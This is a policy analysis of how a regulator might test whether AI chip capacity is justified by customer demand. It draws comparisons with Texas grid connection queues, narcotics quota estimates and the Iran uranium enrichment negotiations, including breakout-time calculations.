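Serving customers would not justify most of the compute capacity of a developer like Anthropic unless the test allowed a large margin. Paying and free users together accounted for at most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Doubling that share to allow for peak demand would raise it to about two-thirds, and the rest would still need another justification. This estimate assumes that spending roughly tracks chip time and that the cost of serving customers doesn't already include idle chips.

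Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can give them, and Google reports a similar shortage. This is a reasonable argument for buying more chips. It is a less convincing explanation for the chips Anthropic already had, because the company was using most of its compute for other purposes while customers waited. Anthropic presumably considered training and research more valuable than using that compute to serve more customers.

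A regulator that accepts only customer demand as a reason for compute would have to treat most of this capacity as surplus, even if every declaration were honest. If it also accepts development, it needs another way to limit the total. It could ask the developer to justify planned growth or set rules on how the developer divides its compute, but token counts would not be enough for either.

The operator can also train on the chips that customer demand justifies when customers are not using them. At 30% utilisation, the invented service needs about 510,000 chips at its peak but only half of them on average. If the operator could use all the spare time for training at 40% utilisation, it would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 days.

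## Can projected demand justify capacity?

If a regulator counted only present demand, it would reject orders from almost any growing provider. Anthropic, for example, books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A provider whose demand triples every year will need about five times its present capacity in 18 months. The translation company cited growth at this rate as one possible reason for its 7,000 surplus chips. It would have to turn away most of its new customers if the regulator approved only enough chips for today's peak, but a regulator that accepted any forecast would let the company justify any number of chips.

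New capacity also tends to arrive in large blocks. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic warns investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue it will support. Even a provider with an accurate forecast may therefore have surplus capacity for some months after a delivery.

### How accurate have forecasts been?

Anthropic planned to grow about tenfold in 2026. In May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was growing at a rate that could make it 80 times as big by the end of the year, according to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. Clubic's *Ça nous a surpris* (2026) reports that the rate covered both revenue and usage in the first quarter, and that subscribers had experienced slowdowns at busy hours and reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

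The annual rates make the error look larger than it was. Demand that grows 80-fold in a year roughly triples each quarter, while demand that grows tenfold rises to about 1.8 times its starting level. So after that quarter, demand was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for.

Growth then slowed. Quarterly revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), which is about 3.6-fold growth in half a year. The planned tenfold annual growth would have given 3.2-fold, and the first quarter's 80-fold annual rate would have given almost ninefold, so the original plan predicted the next two quarters much better than the latest growth rate did. A regulator that had revised its forecast to match the first quarter would have approved far too much capacity by the autumn, at least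 if compute needs had followed revenue. The previous section showed that they often don't, so a forecast for this purpose should be in tokens.

Anthropic had also chosen to risk leaving some demand unmet rather than buy too much compute. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in February that if the company bought compute for tenfold growth and got fivefold growth, it would go bankrupt. A company's orders therefore reflect how much risk it will accept as well as how much demand it expects.

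OpenAI criticised this caution in a memo to investors, writing that with hindsight it "looks less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Mint reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and expected more than 10 in 2027 and about 30 by 2030. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI was defending its own heavy spending, so it had a reason to present Anthropic's shortage as a mistake.

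OpenAI has changed how it describes its plans. In late 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company was giving investors a figure of about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't show how much the plan shrank, if it shrank at all. A regulator could score a company's forecasts only if the company stated the same quantity for the same dates each time.

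### Inflated requests in Texas

Electricity regulators already deal with applicants who ask for more than they will use. In Texas, data centres and other large consumers apply to ERCOT to connect to the state's main power grid, which it runs. By summer 2026, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. Demand on the grid has never exceeded about 91 gigawatts. According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the state's chief utility regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

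Developers have good reason to request more capacity than they need. An application costs little compared with a data centre, and a place in the queue may be valuable. A developer that wants one site can also apply at several and keep whichever connection comes first, so the same project appears in the queue several times.

POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) describes how Texas has tried to identify serious projects. A 2025 law requires applicants to disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state, but this would not reveal a duplicate in another state. Applicants also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's first joint study of large projects. ERCOT planned to check a sample of applicants for evidence such as equipment orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with future users.

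In September, ERCOT provisionally admitted 362 projects totaling 194 gigawatts to the study. It excluded 373 projects totaling 302 gigawatts, about 60% of the capacity it sorted. Exclusion does not prove that a request was speculative or a duplicate, because a real project could have missed the deadline for posting security. Excluded projects can enter a later round.

The security is also small enough that a speculator might pay it. The Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, or over 700 chips per megawatt. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At that price, the chips for one megawatt would cost about $29 million, nearly 600 times the security.

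In August, the governor ordered an audit of the whole queue and threatened to deny connections to projects that did not cooperate. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT surveyed 461 data centres and had to verify that the projects in the study were ready to build, for example by asking for permits and a lease or deed. About 95% responded, although the state had struggled to get similar information before. But only six had agreed by early December to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December.

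The Texas experience suggests that companies will supply detailed evidence when approval depends on it. But this evidence mostly shows whether a developer will build a data centre. A developer with land, permits and a construction contract could still fill the building with chips for a training run.

### What purchase commitments show

A binding contract for compute is stronger evidence of what a company expects to need than a forecast is, because the company will lose money if it doesn't use the capacity. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this, about 8%, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half falls due before the end of 2030.

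Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves their capacity unused. But from March 2027, it can end its contract of up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit at 90 days' notice. According to Infobae, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had reported a week earlier is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. An inspector should give that portion, about a quarter of the total, less weight.

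The amounts can also change quickly. In late September, a Reuters story carried by KSL reported that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave a minimum of $31.4 billion for Microsoft and a maximum of $84.5 billion for the SpaceX deal. Five weeks later, both figures were 43% higher. A regulator would therefore need to know the date of a commitment as well as its size.

Other companies carry part of the risk. Epoch AI describes about $15.2 billion in loans for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Google will provide conditional support if Fluidstack, the data-centre company renting them, stops paying rent. The lenders presumably consider the forecast plausible, but Google's guarantee makes them less dependent on it. Google has an interest in the growth of a company that buys its chips.

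An inspector cannot learn from any of these contracts what the chips are for. Most of Anthropic's compute spending has gone to work other than serving customers, so the same contract could reflect either a forecast of more customers or a plan for larger training runs. A state that wanted chips for training could also afford capacity that no customer would use. Commitments are most useful for exposing a company that forecasts huge demand but has ordered almost nothing to meet it.

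### A staged test

A regulator can reduce its dependence on any one forecast by approving capacity in stages and checking the forecast at each one. The test would have six steps:

1. The company forecasts the number of tokens it will handle at peak, for each service and each half-year, and names the model and response speed it plans to offer. It lists compute for development separately. The inspector converts the tokens into chips using measured throughput.
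2. Independent forecasters produce a low and a high forecast for the same dates.
3. The regulator adds a margin for failures and unexpected peaks.
4. The regulator approves the order but lets the company switch on the chips in stages.
5. At the end of each stage, inspectors compare verified use with the forecasts.
6. The forecasters correct their figures, and the regulator sets the next stage from the new ones.

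Suppose the translation company had applied before it bought its surplus, with the same forecast of fivefold growth in 18 months.

| Chips needed at peak | Now | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's forecast | 2,000 | 3,400 | 10,000 |
| High independent forecast | 2,000 | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| Low independent forecast | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |

With a margin of 30%, the low forecast justifies 5,200 chips after 18 months and the high forecast justifies 10,400. The regulator could guarantee approval for the first 5,200, so that the company can finance them, and let the company order the rest at its own risk. For the first six months, the company could switch on about 4,200 chips, enough for the high forecast for that period plus the margin.

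Suppose peak use after six months is 2,900 chips. The company's forecast was 17% too high, while the independent forecasts were on either side of the true figure. If the forecasters keep their high growth rate and apply it to actual use, the next limit is about 6,000 chips. If the regulator had accepted the company's forecast at the start and applied the same margin, it would have approved 13,000.

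The independent forecasts would be hard to make well. Forecasters could start from past growth, but even small differences in the rate matter over 18 months. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You). Over 18 months, those rates multiply spending by 8 and about 5, respectively. The spending figures also include research, so the forecasters would have to isolate the growth in spending on serving customers.

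Verifiers would also need to compare the total of all companies' forecasts with the likely size of the market. Three companies might each sincerely expect to win the same customers, so each forecast could look reasonable by itself even though at most one could come true.

Actual use can also be a misleading measure of demand. A company with too few chips can't serve all its customers, so its use will stay low and seem to confirm a low forecast. Inspectors should therefore also look for waiting lists, refused requests, usage limits and slowdowns like Anthropic's in early 2026. A company with too many chips could inflate its use by giving away free access or switching to a larger model than it declared. Comparing tokens as well as occupied chips would expose the larger model, but not the free access.

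Staging the approval works only if someone can hold the undelivered chips without a large loss. A supplier can often sell chips to another customer, but a half-empty building keeps costing its owner money. Texas plans something similar for electricity. In its study, ERCOT will allocate each qualifying project a separate number of megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032. In November, the utility commission's staff proposed a standard contract with minimum charges based on the peak demand a customer contracts for. The contract would also let ERCOT reassign some of the customer's transmission capacity in specified circumstances. A developer that had inflated its forecast would then pay for the excess capacity and might lose that capacity to other customers.

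### Annual estimates of medical need

Governments have used a system like this for narcotic medicines for decades. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which covers morphine and other opioids, each government sends an annual estimate of its medical and scientific needs to the International Narcotics Control Board, an independent body. The government estimates each drug separately, includes the stocks it intends to hold, and tells the Board what method it used. The Board can ask for an explanation. If a government sends no estimate, the Board makes one for it.

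The estimate then limits supply. In any year, a country may manufacture and import only as much of a drug as it needs for the estimated uses and stocks, plus its exports. If it exceeds the limit, it must deduct any excess left at the end of the year from the next year's supply. A government can submit a supplementary estimate during the year if it explains why its needs have changed. After the year ends, it reports what it manufactured, consumed and stored, so the Board can compare the estimate with the outcome.

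These estimates have been both too high and too low. Governments often base them on past consumption, which is a poor measure of need in a country where hospitals have few painkillers. A *Lancet* commission reported in 2017 that low-income countries received about 0.1 tonnes of the 298.5 tonnes of opioids, measured as morphine, distributed worldwide each year. Low estimates are only one cause of this shortage, along with cost, too few trained staff and fear of addiction.

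The United States made the opposite mistake with opioids. Its Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets national production quotas from estimates of legitimate need. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA had let the quota for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, grow by about 400% between 2002 and 2013, while deaths from opioid overdoses rose. Doctors had prescribed the pills, so there was real demand for them, but some of it didn't reflect medical need.

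Shortages occur under American drug controls too. Astral Codex Ten, a doctor's blog, compares proposed rules for AI chips with those for medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The doctor considers the drug rules tolerable overall but complains of paperwork, missed prescriptions and "occasional crippling shortages".

The convention shows that states will submit forecasts of need to an international body and accept limits based on them. It gives less reason to expect accurate forecasts, even though medical need changes much more slowly than demand for AI. A surplus of chips is also harder to correct than a surplus of drugs. Patients use up drugs, so a smaller supply the next year can remove the excess, but chips can keep working for years. A regulator that approved too many chips would have to wait for demand to catch up or make the owner give some up.

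### What a margin permits

A margin is there to absorb errors like these, but the operator can use the same chips for training. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the time a run would take:

seconds = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Suppose a service needs 500,000 H100-equivalents at its peak and the regulator allows a margin of 30%, or 150,000 more. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and trains at 35% utilisation. Without interrupting the service, the spare chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold in California's law, in about 110 days.

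| Margin | Spare chips | Days for the run on spare chips | Days for the run on all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No run possible | 33 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 331 | 30 |
| 30% | 150,000 | 110 | 25 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 66 | 22 |
| 100% | 500,000 | 33 | 17 |

The run on the 150,000 spare chips would take about 193 days at 20% utilisation and about 64 days at 60%. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers and kept utilisation at 35%, the time would fall to about 55 days, because the chips' peak speed would double.

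The table also leaves out the chips that sit idle when demand is below its peak. If average demand is half the peak, using those chips as well as the margin would shorten the run to about 41 days. In practice it would take longer, because the number of free chips would change throughout the day and large training runs work best on a fixed set of chips.

A regulator could use the formula in reverse to choose the margin. If it wanted a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on spare chips to take at least 180 days, it could allow about 92,000 spare chips, or a margin of 18%. It would have to repeat the calculation for each operator, because 18% of a fleet ten times as large could complete the same run in 18 days.

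### Generous or tight?

One argument for a generous margin is that when a provider underestimates demand, customers lose service and the provider may have to buy expensive compute at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Deliveries can also be late. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that Anthropic loses revenue if its data centres arrive after its customers do, and pays for idle computers if the customers never come. A tight margin would make shortages more common, and would probably be hardest on new companies, which have no record to support their forecasts.

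Yet even a generous margin would not absorb the growth that AI companies plan for. A 30% margin would last about six weeks if demand grew tenfold a year, and about three months if it tripled. To cover 18 months of growth, the margin would have to be several times the present need, and the operator could use most of it for training until the customers arrived. Shorter stages would allow for growth better, with a smaller margin kept for failures and peaks.

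A tight margin also limits what several operators could do together. If ten companies each had the 150,000 spare chips in the example and rented them all to one developer, the developer could finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 days, provided the links between the chips were fast enough. A regulator that approved each company separately might not notice how much spare capacity it had allowed in total.

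Some of the spare capacity could instead belong to a shared reserve, from which providers rent chips when demand exceeds their forecasts. Providers are unlikely to all run short at once, so the reserve could be smaller than their separate margins combined. Anthropic's deal for all of Colossus 1 in May 2026 shows that a large block of chips can move from one company to another. The reserve's owner would need to keep enough chips free, and inspectors would have to watch those chips as closely as any others.

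Forecasts are easiest to abuse when the promised service doesn't exist yet, as with the reactors that Iran said it would build to use its enriched uranium. A regulator then has good reason to approve a small first stage with almost no margin. It could be more generous to a company whose forecasts have been accurate for several years.

A tight margin gives less protection if the operator is willing to lose its customers. Reducing the margin from 30% to nothing would prevent a training run on spare chips, but it would add only about eight days to a run on the whole fleet. Customers would notice if a service that large stopped, so other states would probably know that something had changed. They would then have about a month to respond.

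## How was need tested for uranium enrichment, and does the method carry over?

In 2014, Iran and six world powers argued over how many centrifuges Iran needed to fuel its nuclear reactors. A centrifuge plant can supply either reactors or bombs, so the negotiators faced much the same problem as a regulator deciding how many AI chips a service needs. Iran based most of its case on fuel it expected to need years later. The other governments were more concerned with how quickly the same centrifuges could produce material for a bomb.

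### From reactor fuel to weapons material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that releases energy in most reactors. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry guide. Enrichment plants raise the uranium-235 share by feeding uranium gas into centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes in which the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect many in a cascade that enriches the gas step by step.

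Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU) and the capacity of a plant in SWU per year. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The function V gives a higher value to uranium that is further from an even mixture of the two isotopes, so the formula measures how much separation the plant has achieved.

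Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station, uses about 27 tonnes of 3.5% enriched uranium a year. Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* that making this fuel would take about 100,000 SWU. The SWU formula gives 98,000 if the enrichment plant leaves 0.4% uranium-235 in its waste. If the plant leaves only 0.25%, it needs 130,000 SWU but uses about 80 tonnes less natural uranium. Even for a single reactor with a known fuel, the calculated need therefore depends on how much uranium-235 the operator chooses to leave in the waste.

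A bomb requires much less enrichment work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its planning figure for one weapon, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. By the same formula, producing that takes about 4,800 SWU with waste at 0.4% and 5,800 with waste at 0.25%. A year's fuel for Bushehr takes just over 20 times as much in either case, because a reactor uses tonnes of uranium rather than kilograms.

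The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a US nonprofit, made a similar estimate earlier (IEER 2005). It calculated that 1% of the enrichment capacity needed to fuel a thousand large reactors could make enough uranium for at least 175 weapons a year. The capacity needed to fuel one reactor could therefore make enough for about 17.

Starting with a stock of reactor fuel material reduces the enrichment work further. Glaser and colleagues estimate that producing one bomb's worth from 3.4% uranium takes only about 1,500 SWU, because roughly two-thirds of the work has already been done. A plant can also change purpose quickly because each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant built for reactor fuel could start producing weapons material within days.

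### "Practical needs"

Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed an interim agreement in Geneva in November 2013. According to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, Iran would stop enriching above 5% for six months, install no additional centrifuges and give inspectors daily access to its two enrichment plants. The final agreement would allow an enrichment programme "consistent with practical needs", with limits on its capacity, enrichment level and stocks.

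The interim agreement did not define practical needs. It did not specify which reactors counted, whether they had to exist yet or whether Iran could count fuel that it was able to buy abroad. The possible answers differed by a factor of more than a thousand:

| What counts as need | SWU per year |
|---|---|
| Tehran research reactor | 830 |
| Arak research reactor, if converted to 5% fuel | 750 to 3,000 |
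| Bushehr, if Iran replaced the Russian fuel | About 100,000 |
| Iran's stated need | 190,000 |
| Parliament's goal of 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power | Over 2 million |

Iran's operating centrifuges provided 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year, more than its research reactors would use but less than a tenth of what Bushehr required.

In July 2014, Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, put Iran's enrichment need at 190,000 SWU. He added that the need might not arise for five years or more, according to IPS's *Khamenei Remarks Show Both Sides Maneuvre on Enrichment*. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, tied the figure to the end of Russia's fuel contract for Bushehr, which was eight years away.

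ISNA's *Iran needs 190.000 enrichment SWUs for N. plant annual fuel* (2014) reports that Salehi also insisted on counting SWU instead of machines. If each centrifuge provided 10 SWU a year, Iran would need only 19,000, about as many as it had already installed. But Glaser and colleagues put the output of its first-generation machine, the IR-1, at no more than 1 SWU a year, so the same capacity would take at least 190,000 IR-1s. An agreement that limited only the number of machines would have allowed Iran to increase its capacity about tenfold by replacing IR-1s with 10-SWU machines. Converting AI chips into H100-equivalents prevents the same mistake by accounting for differences in chip performance.

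A week later, an Iranian website close to the government published the calculation behind the claim. *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs*, a summary from the United States Institute of Peace, gives the result for Bushehr as 190,738 SWU, nearly twice the estimate by Glaser and colleagues. By the formula above, 27 tonnes of 3.5% fuel would take that much work only if the plant left about 0.12% uranium-235 in its waste. Russian plants normally leave even less, so the figure was physically possible, but it was much more work than the reactor required.

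The Iranian report also explained why Iran wanted to make its own fuel. Iran had owned 10% of Eurodif, a European enrichment company, without receiving its share of the output, and had failed to obtain fuel for the Tehran reactor in 2009. The report estimated that if Iran built 20 reactors, a cut in supply could cost it $4 billion a year. These reasons supported having some domestic capacity, but they did not show that Iran needed 190,000 SWU in 2014. The Tehran reactor's 830 SWU was less than 0.5% of that amount, and Iran had already stockpiled enough material to fuel the reactor for at least a decade.

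### The Russian contract

The Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, challenged the assumption that Russian deliveries would end. In *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment*, Kimball and Davenport quote the 1992 agreement between Russia and Iran, which committed Russian organisations to supply fuel "for the entire lifespan of the nuclear power plant". The contract due to expire was only the first under that agreement. Iran was also discussing up to four more Russian reactors, but Kimball and Davenport expected the first of these to be at least a decade away and probably to come with its own fuel.

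They recommended halving the 10,000 operating centrifuges and allowing more in 15 or 20 years only if Iran had by then built reactors for which it could not obtain foreign fuel. Plans to build such reactors would not have justified an expansion.

A manufacturer also has to turn enriched uranium into pellets and sealed fuel assemblies that fit the particular reactor before it can be used as fuel. Hibbs (2014), in *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr*, points out that Iran lacked the infrastructure, experience and intellectual property to do this for Bushehr. Without Russian cooperation, more centrifuges would not have given Iran a secure fuel supply. An inspector could similarly check whether the operator of a declared AI service has the model, software and customers to use the chips.

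King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) calls the figure odd because it was too high for Bushehr alone and far too low for the 5 to 20 reactors Iranian officials had discussed. It suggests that Khamenei may have expected negotiators to reduce the figure. A declared need can therefore be an opening negotiating position, which is another reason not to treat it as a forecast.

Security of supply is harder to dismiss as a reason for domestic enrichment. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if it cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more, which a country might reasonably pay as insurance. They add that the market works well when supplier and customer are on friendly terms, and that no state had yet supplied nuclear fuel to an enemy.

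A government could make the same case for AI chips. It might admit that its companies could rent computing capacity or buy AI services abroad, but still argue that a foreign supplier could cut them off. A regulator would have to decide whether protection against that risk counts as a need. For Iran, counting it as a need raised the justified capacity from under 4,000 SWU to about 100,000.

### Breakout time

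The negotiators could also choose a limit based on breakout time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of chips as a means of regulating AI, defines this as the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. An analyst estimates it by dividing the SWU needed for one bomb by the plant's annual capacity.

Glaser and colleagues estimated that Iran could produce enough material in about two months if it used all its installed IR-1 centrifuges and its stock of low-enriched uranium. Western negotiators seemed to want 6 to 12 months, to give other governments time to detect the attempt and respond. Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator whom Hibbs quotes, thought that more than a few thousand IR-1 centrifuges would make breakout unacceptably fast.

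The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action or *JCPOA*, followed in July 2015. It repeated the phrase "consistent with practical needs" in its preamble. Its main limits on enrichment were:

- 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, for 10 years
- enrichment to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years
- a stock of no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, for 15 years

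The centrifuge limit does not match any of the civil needs in the table above. At 0.7 to 1 SWU per machine, 5,060 centrifuges provide about 3,500 to 5,100 SWU a year, at most about 5% of what Bushehr would use and several times what the Tehran reactor needed. But the limit does match a breakout time of about a year:

| Capacity | SWU per year | Time to enrich one bomb's worth of natural uranium |
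|---|---|---|
| 2015 limit | 3,500 to 5,100 | 11 to 16 months |
| Centrifuges operating in 2014 | 7,000 to 10,000 | 6 to 8 months |
| A plant to fuel Bushehr | 100,000 | 17 days |
| Iran's stated need | 190,000 | 9 days |

These times assume 4,800 SWU per bomb and leave out any time spent converting the plant. Starting from 3.4% uranium would take about a third as long, which is why the agreement also limited how much of it could be held. One bomb would require about 930 kg of 3.4% uranium. With the permitted 203 kg, the time under the 2015 limit falls only to between 9 and 14 months.

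The agreement postponed the dispute over Iran's future fuel needs. Its preamble describes the first limits as the start of a gradual move towards a commercial programme. If Iran had eventually built enough enrichment capacity to fuel Bushehr, its breakout time would have fallen to weeks, even though that capacity would have been proportionate to a real need.

Hibbs thought the negotiators relied too much on breakout calculations, because countries that sought nuclear weapons had mostly used secret, dedicated programmes instead of diverting material from declared plants. He proposed starting at about 10,000 SWU a year, with the output reserved for specific reactors. Iran would earn more capacity by answering inspectors' questions and granting wider access. His proposal resembles the staged test described earlier, except that the next stage would depend on cooperation as well as demand.

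### Iran in late 2026

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By the formula, going from 60% to weapons-grade 90% takes only about 2% of the total work. Iran declared the agreement over in October 2025, mainly in response to the return of international sanctions, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

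A second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and about 8,600 kg of less enriched material. Talks on new limits had not started.

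The 2014 forecast has so far proved wrong. Bushehr was still running on Russian uranium in 2026, five years after Iran had expected to need its own, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Sanctions and war changed Iran's options, so this doesn't show that the forecast was dishonest. But a limit based on it would have allowed 190,000 SWU for a reactor that did not use them.

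The fuel used at Bushehr has also changed and is now enriched to 4.5%, which Iran could not have made under the 2015 limit of 3.67%. Diario de Pernambuco reports that Iran's government now also says it needs to keep its stock of enriched uranium, including the 60% material, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

### Are chips like uranium or like centrifuges?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, by tracking their location and keeping them from rogue actors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* instead compares training with enrichment and the finished model with the enriched product.

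For a test of need, an AI chip is most like a centrifuge. Both can do a certain amount of work per year without being used up. A FLOP then corresponds to a SWU, and a large training run corresponds to enriching enough uranium for a bomb.

Enrichment centrifuges have fewer legitimate uses than AI chips. Enriched uranium mainly fuels power reactors, research reactors and some ships, so a government can name the reactor and others can check its fuel requirements. Even so, the two estimates for Bushehr differed by a factor of almost 2. AI chips run thousands of services, and the calculated need for a single service can vary by a factor of 3 depending on utilisation.

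Operators can probably switch chips from serving customers to training at least as quickly as a centrifuge plant can change its product, since the change is mostly in software. The main delay comes after the switch. A plant large enough to fuel the Bushehr reactor would take about 17 days to enrich uranium for one bomb, while the AI fleet in the earlier example would take about a month to complete a large training run. But a state with the uranium would still have to build a weapon, whereas a developer can use a model soon after training it, so other states might have less time to respond to a training run.

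### Signs of misuse

Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment level directly. Power reactors normally use uranium enriched to no more than 5%, so a 90% sample from a plant declared to make only reactor fuel is strong evidence that the declaration is false. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium also release characteristic particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent.

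Compute has no property like enrichment level, so inspectors need other evidence to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted service. States have also not agreed on an amount of compute equivalent to 25 kg of uranium-235. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP identify models that deserve attention, but a run just above either threshold does not necessarily produce a dangerous model.

Even the enrichment level does not always settle what the uranium is for, because a government can cite a civil or non-explosive use for highly enriched uranium, as Iran did with its naval claim. Particles are also little help in finding an unsuspected site, because a centrifuge plant leaks so little gas that Wood and colleagues consider detection impossible beyond a few kilometres.

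Inspectors can also check the amount of material at an enrichment plant. The uranium entering must equal the product and waste leaving, apart from small losses and whatever remains in the machines. With waste at 0.4%, the plant uses about 10 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of 3.5% fuel and about 290 kg for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors can therefore detect a false report by weighing the containers and testing samples.

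If inspectors return to Iran, they can still weigh and test whatever uranium they find, because uranium lasts. Computing leaves no waste to weigh, so if a year of chip time goes unrecorded, inspectors cannot measure it later. They might find the model that the chips trained, but its owner could easily have moved or hidden it.

### Changing needs and better methods

A reactor uses a fairly stable amount of fuel each year for decades. The uncertain part of Iran's forecast was whether Russia would stop supplying fuel for Bushehr. Iran's wider plans depended on new reactors, but building them takes years and is easy to see, so the other governments could have waited for construction before allowing more centrifuges to fuel them. Demand for an AI service can triple in a year, and inspectors would have nothing comparable to watch. They could see a new data centre, but they couldn't tell from it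 whether customers will need the extra chips.

Efficiency gains affect both uranium enrichment and AI training. Iran Watch's *Iran's Atomic Chief Outlines Country's Enrichment Need in TV Interview* (2014) reports Salehi's figures of less than 2 SWU a year for the IR-1 and 10 for the newer IR-6. European centrifuges can provide about 100. Better centrifuges let a state reach the same capacity with a smaller plant, but they don't change how much separative work a bomb requires. A limit of 5,000 SWU a year would therefore give roughly the same warning in 2035 as in 2015.

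A limit on FLOP becomes less useful over time, because developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. At the rate of progress cited earlier, a run that takes 180 days today would take about 11 days on the same chips in three years. The compute needed to serve customers may fall as well, but not necessarily at the same rate. A regulator would have to recalculate both the need and the margin regularly.

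### Copying the product

Enriching uranium for a second bomb takes a state as much work as for the first, whereas a developer has to train a model only once and can then copy its parameters, or weights, at almost no cost. Anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far fewer chips than the training required. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, points out that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

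Breakout time is a less complete measure for AI than for uranium enrichment. The 2015 agreement was meant to give other governments about a year before Iran had enough material for one bomb, and Iran would have needed more time for each additional one. For AI, the warning period covers only the first training run. If a state or company finishes that run unnoticed, reducing its computing capacity afterwards would limit how widely it could use the model but would not remove the model.

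Copying also weakens some claims of need. If a suitable model is already available, a company that wants to offer a translation service does not need to train one. An inspector could accept the chips for running the service and reject the ones for training. The company might object that the available model is worse or that its owner could withdraw access. Iran gave a similar reason for not relying on Russian fuel.

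### Finding hidden capacity

AI chips are probably easier to find than centrifuges because large data centres use far more power than enrichment plants. Wood and colleagues compare a centrifuge plant's power use per square metre to that of a food-service business. The World Nuclear Association says modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that rate, a plant large enough to fuel Bushehr would draw about 0.6 megawatts on average, while the Colossus 1 data centre has 300 megawatts of capacity. If Colossus 1's chips were as fast as H100s, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days, roughly as long as the enrichment plant would need to enrich uranium for one bomb.

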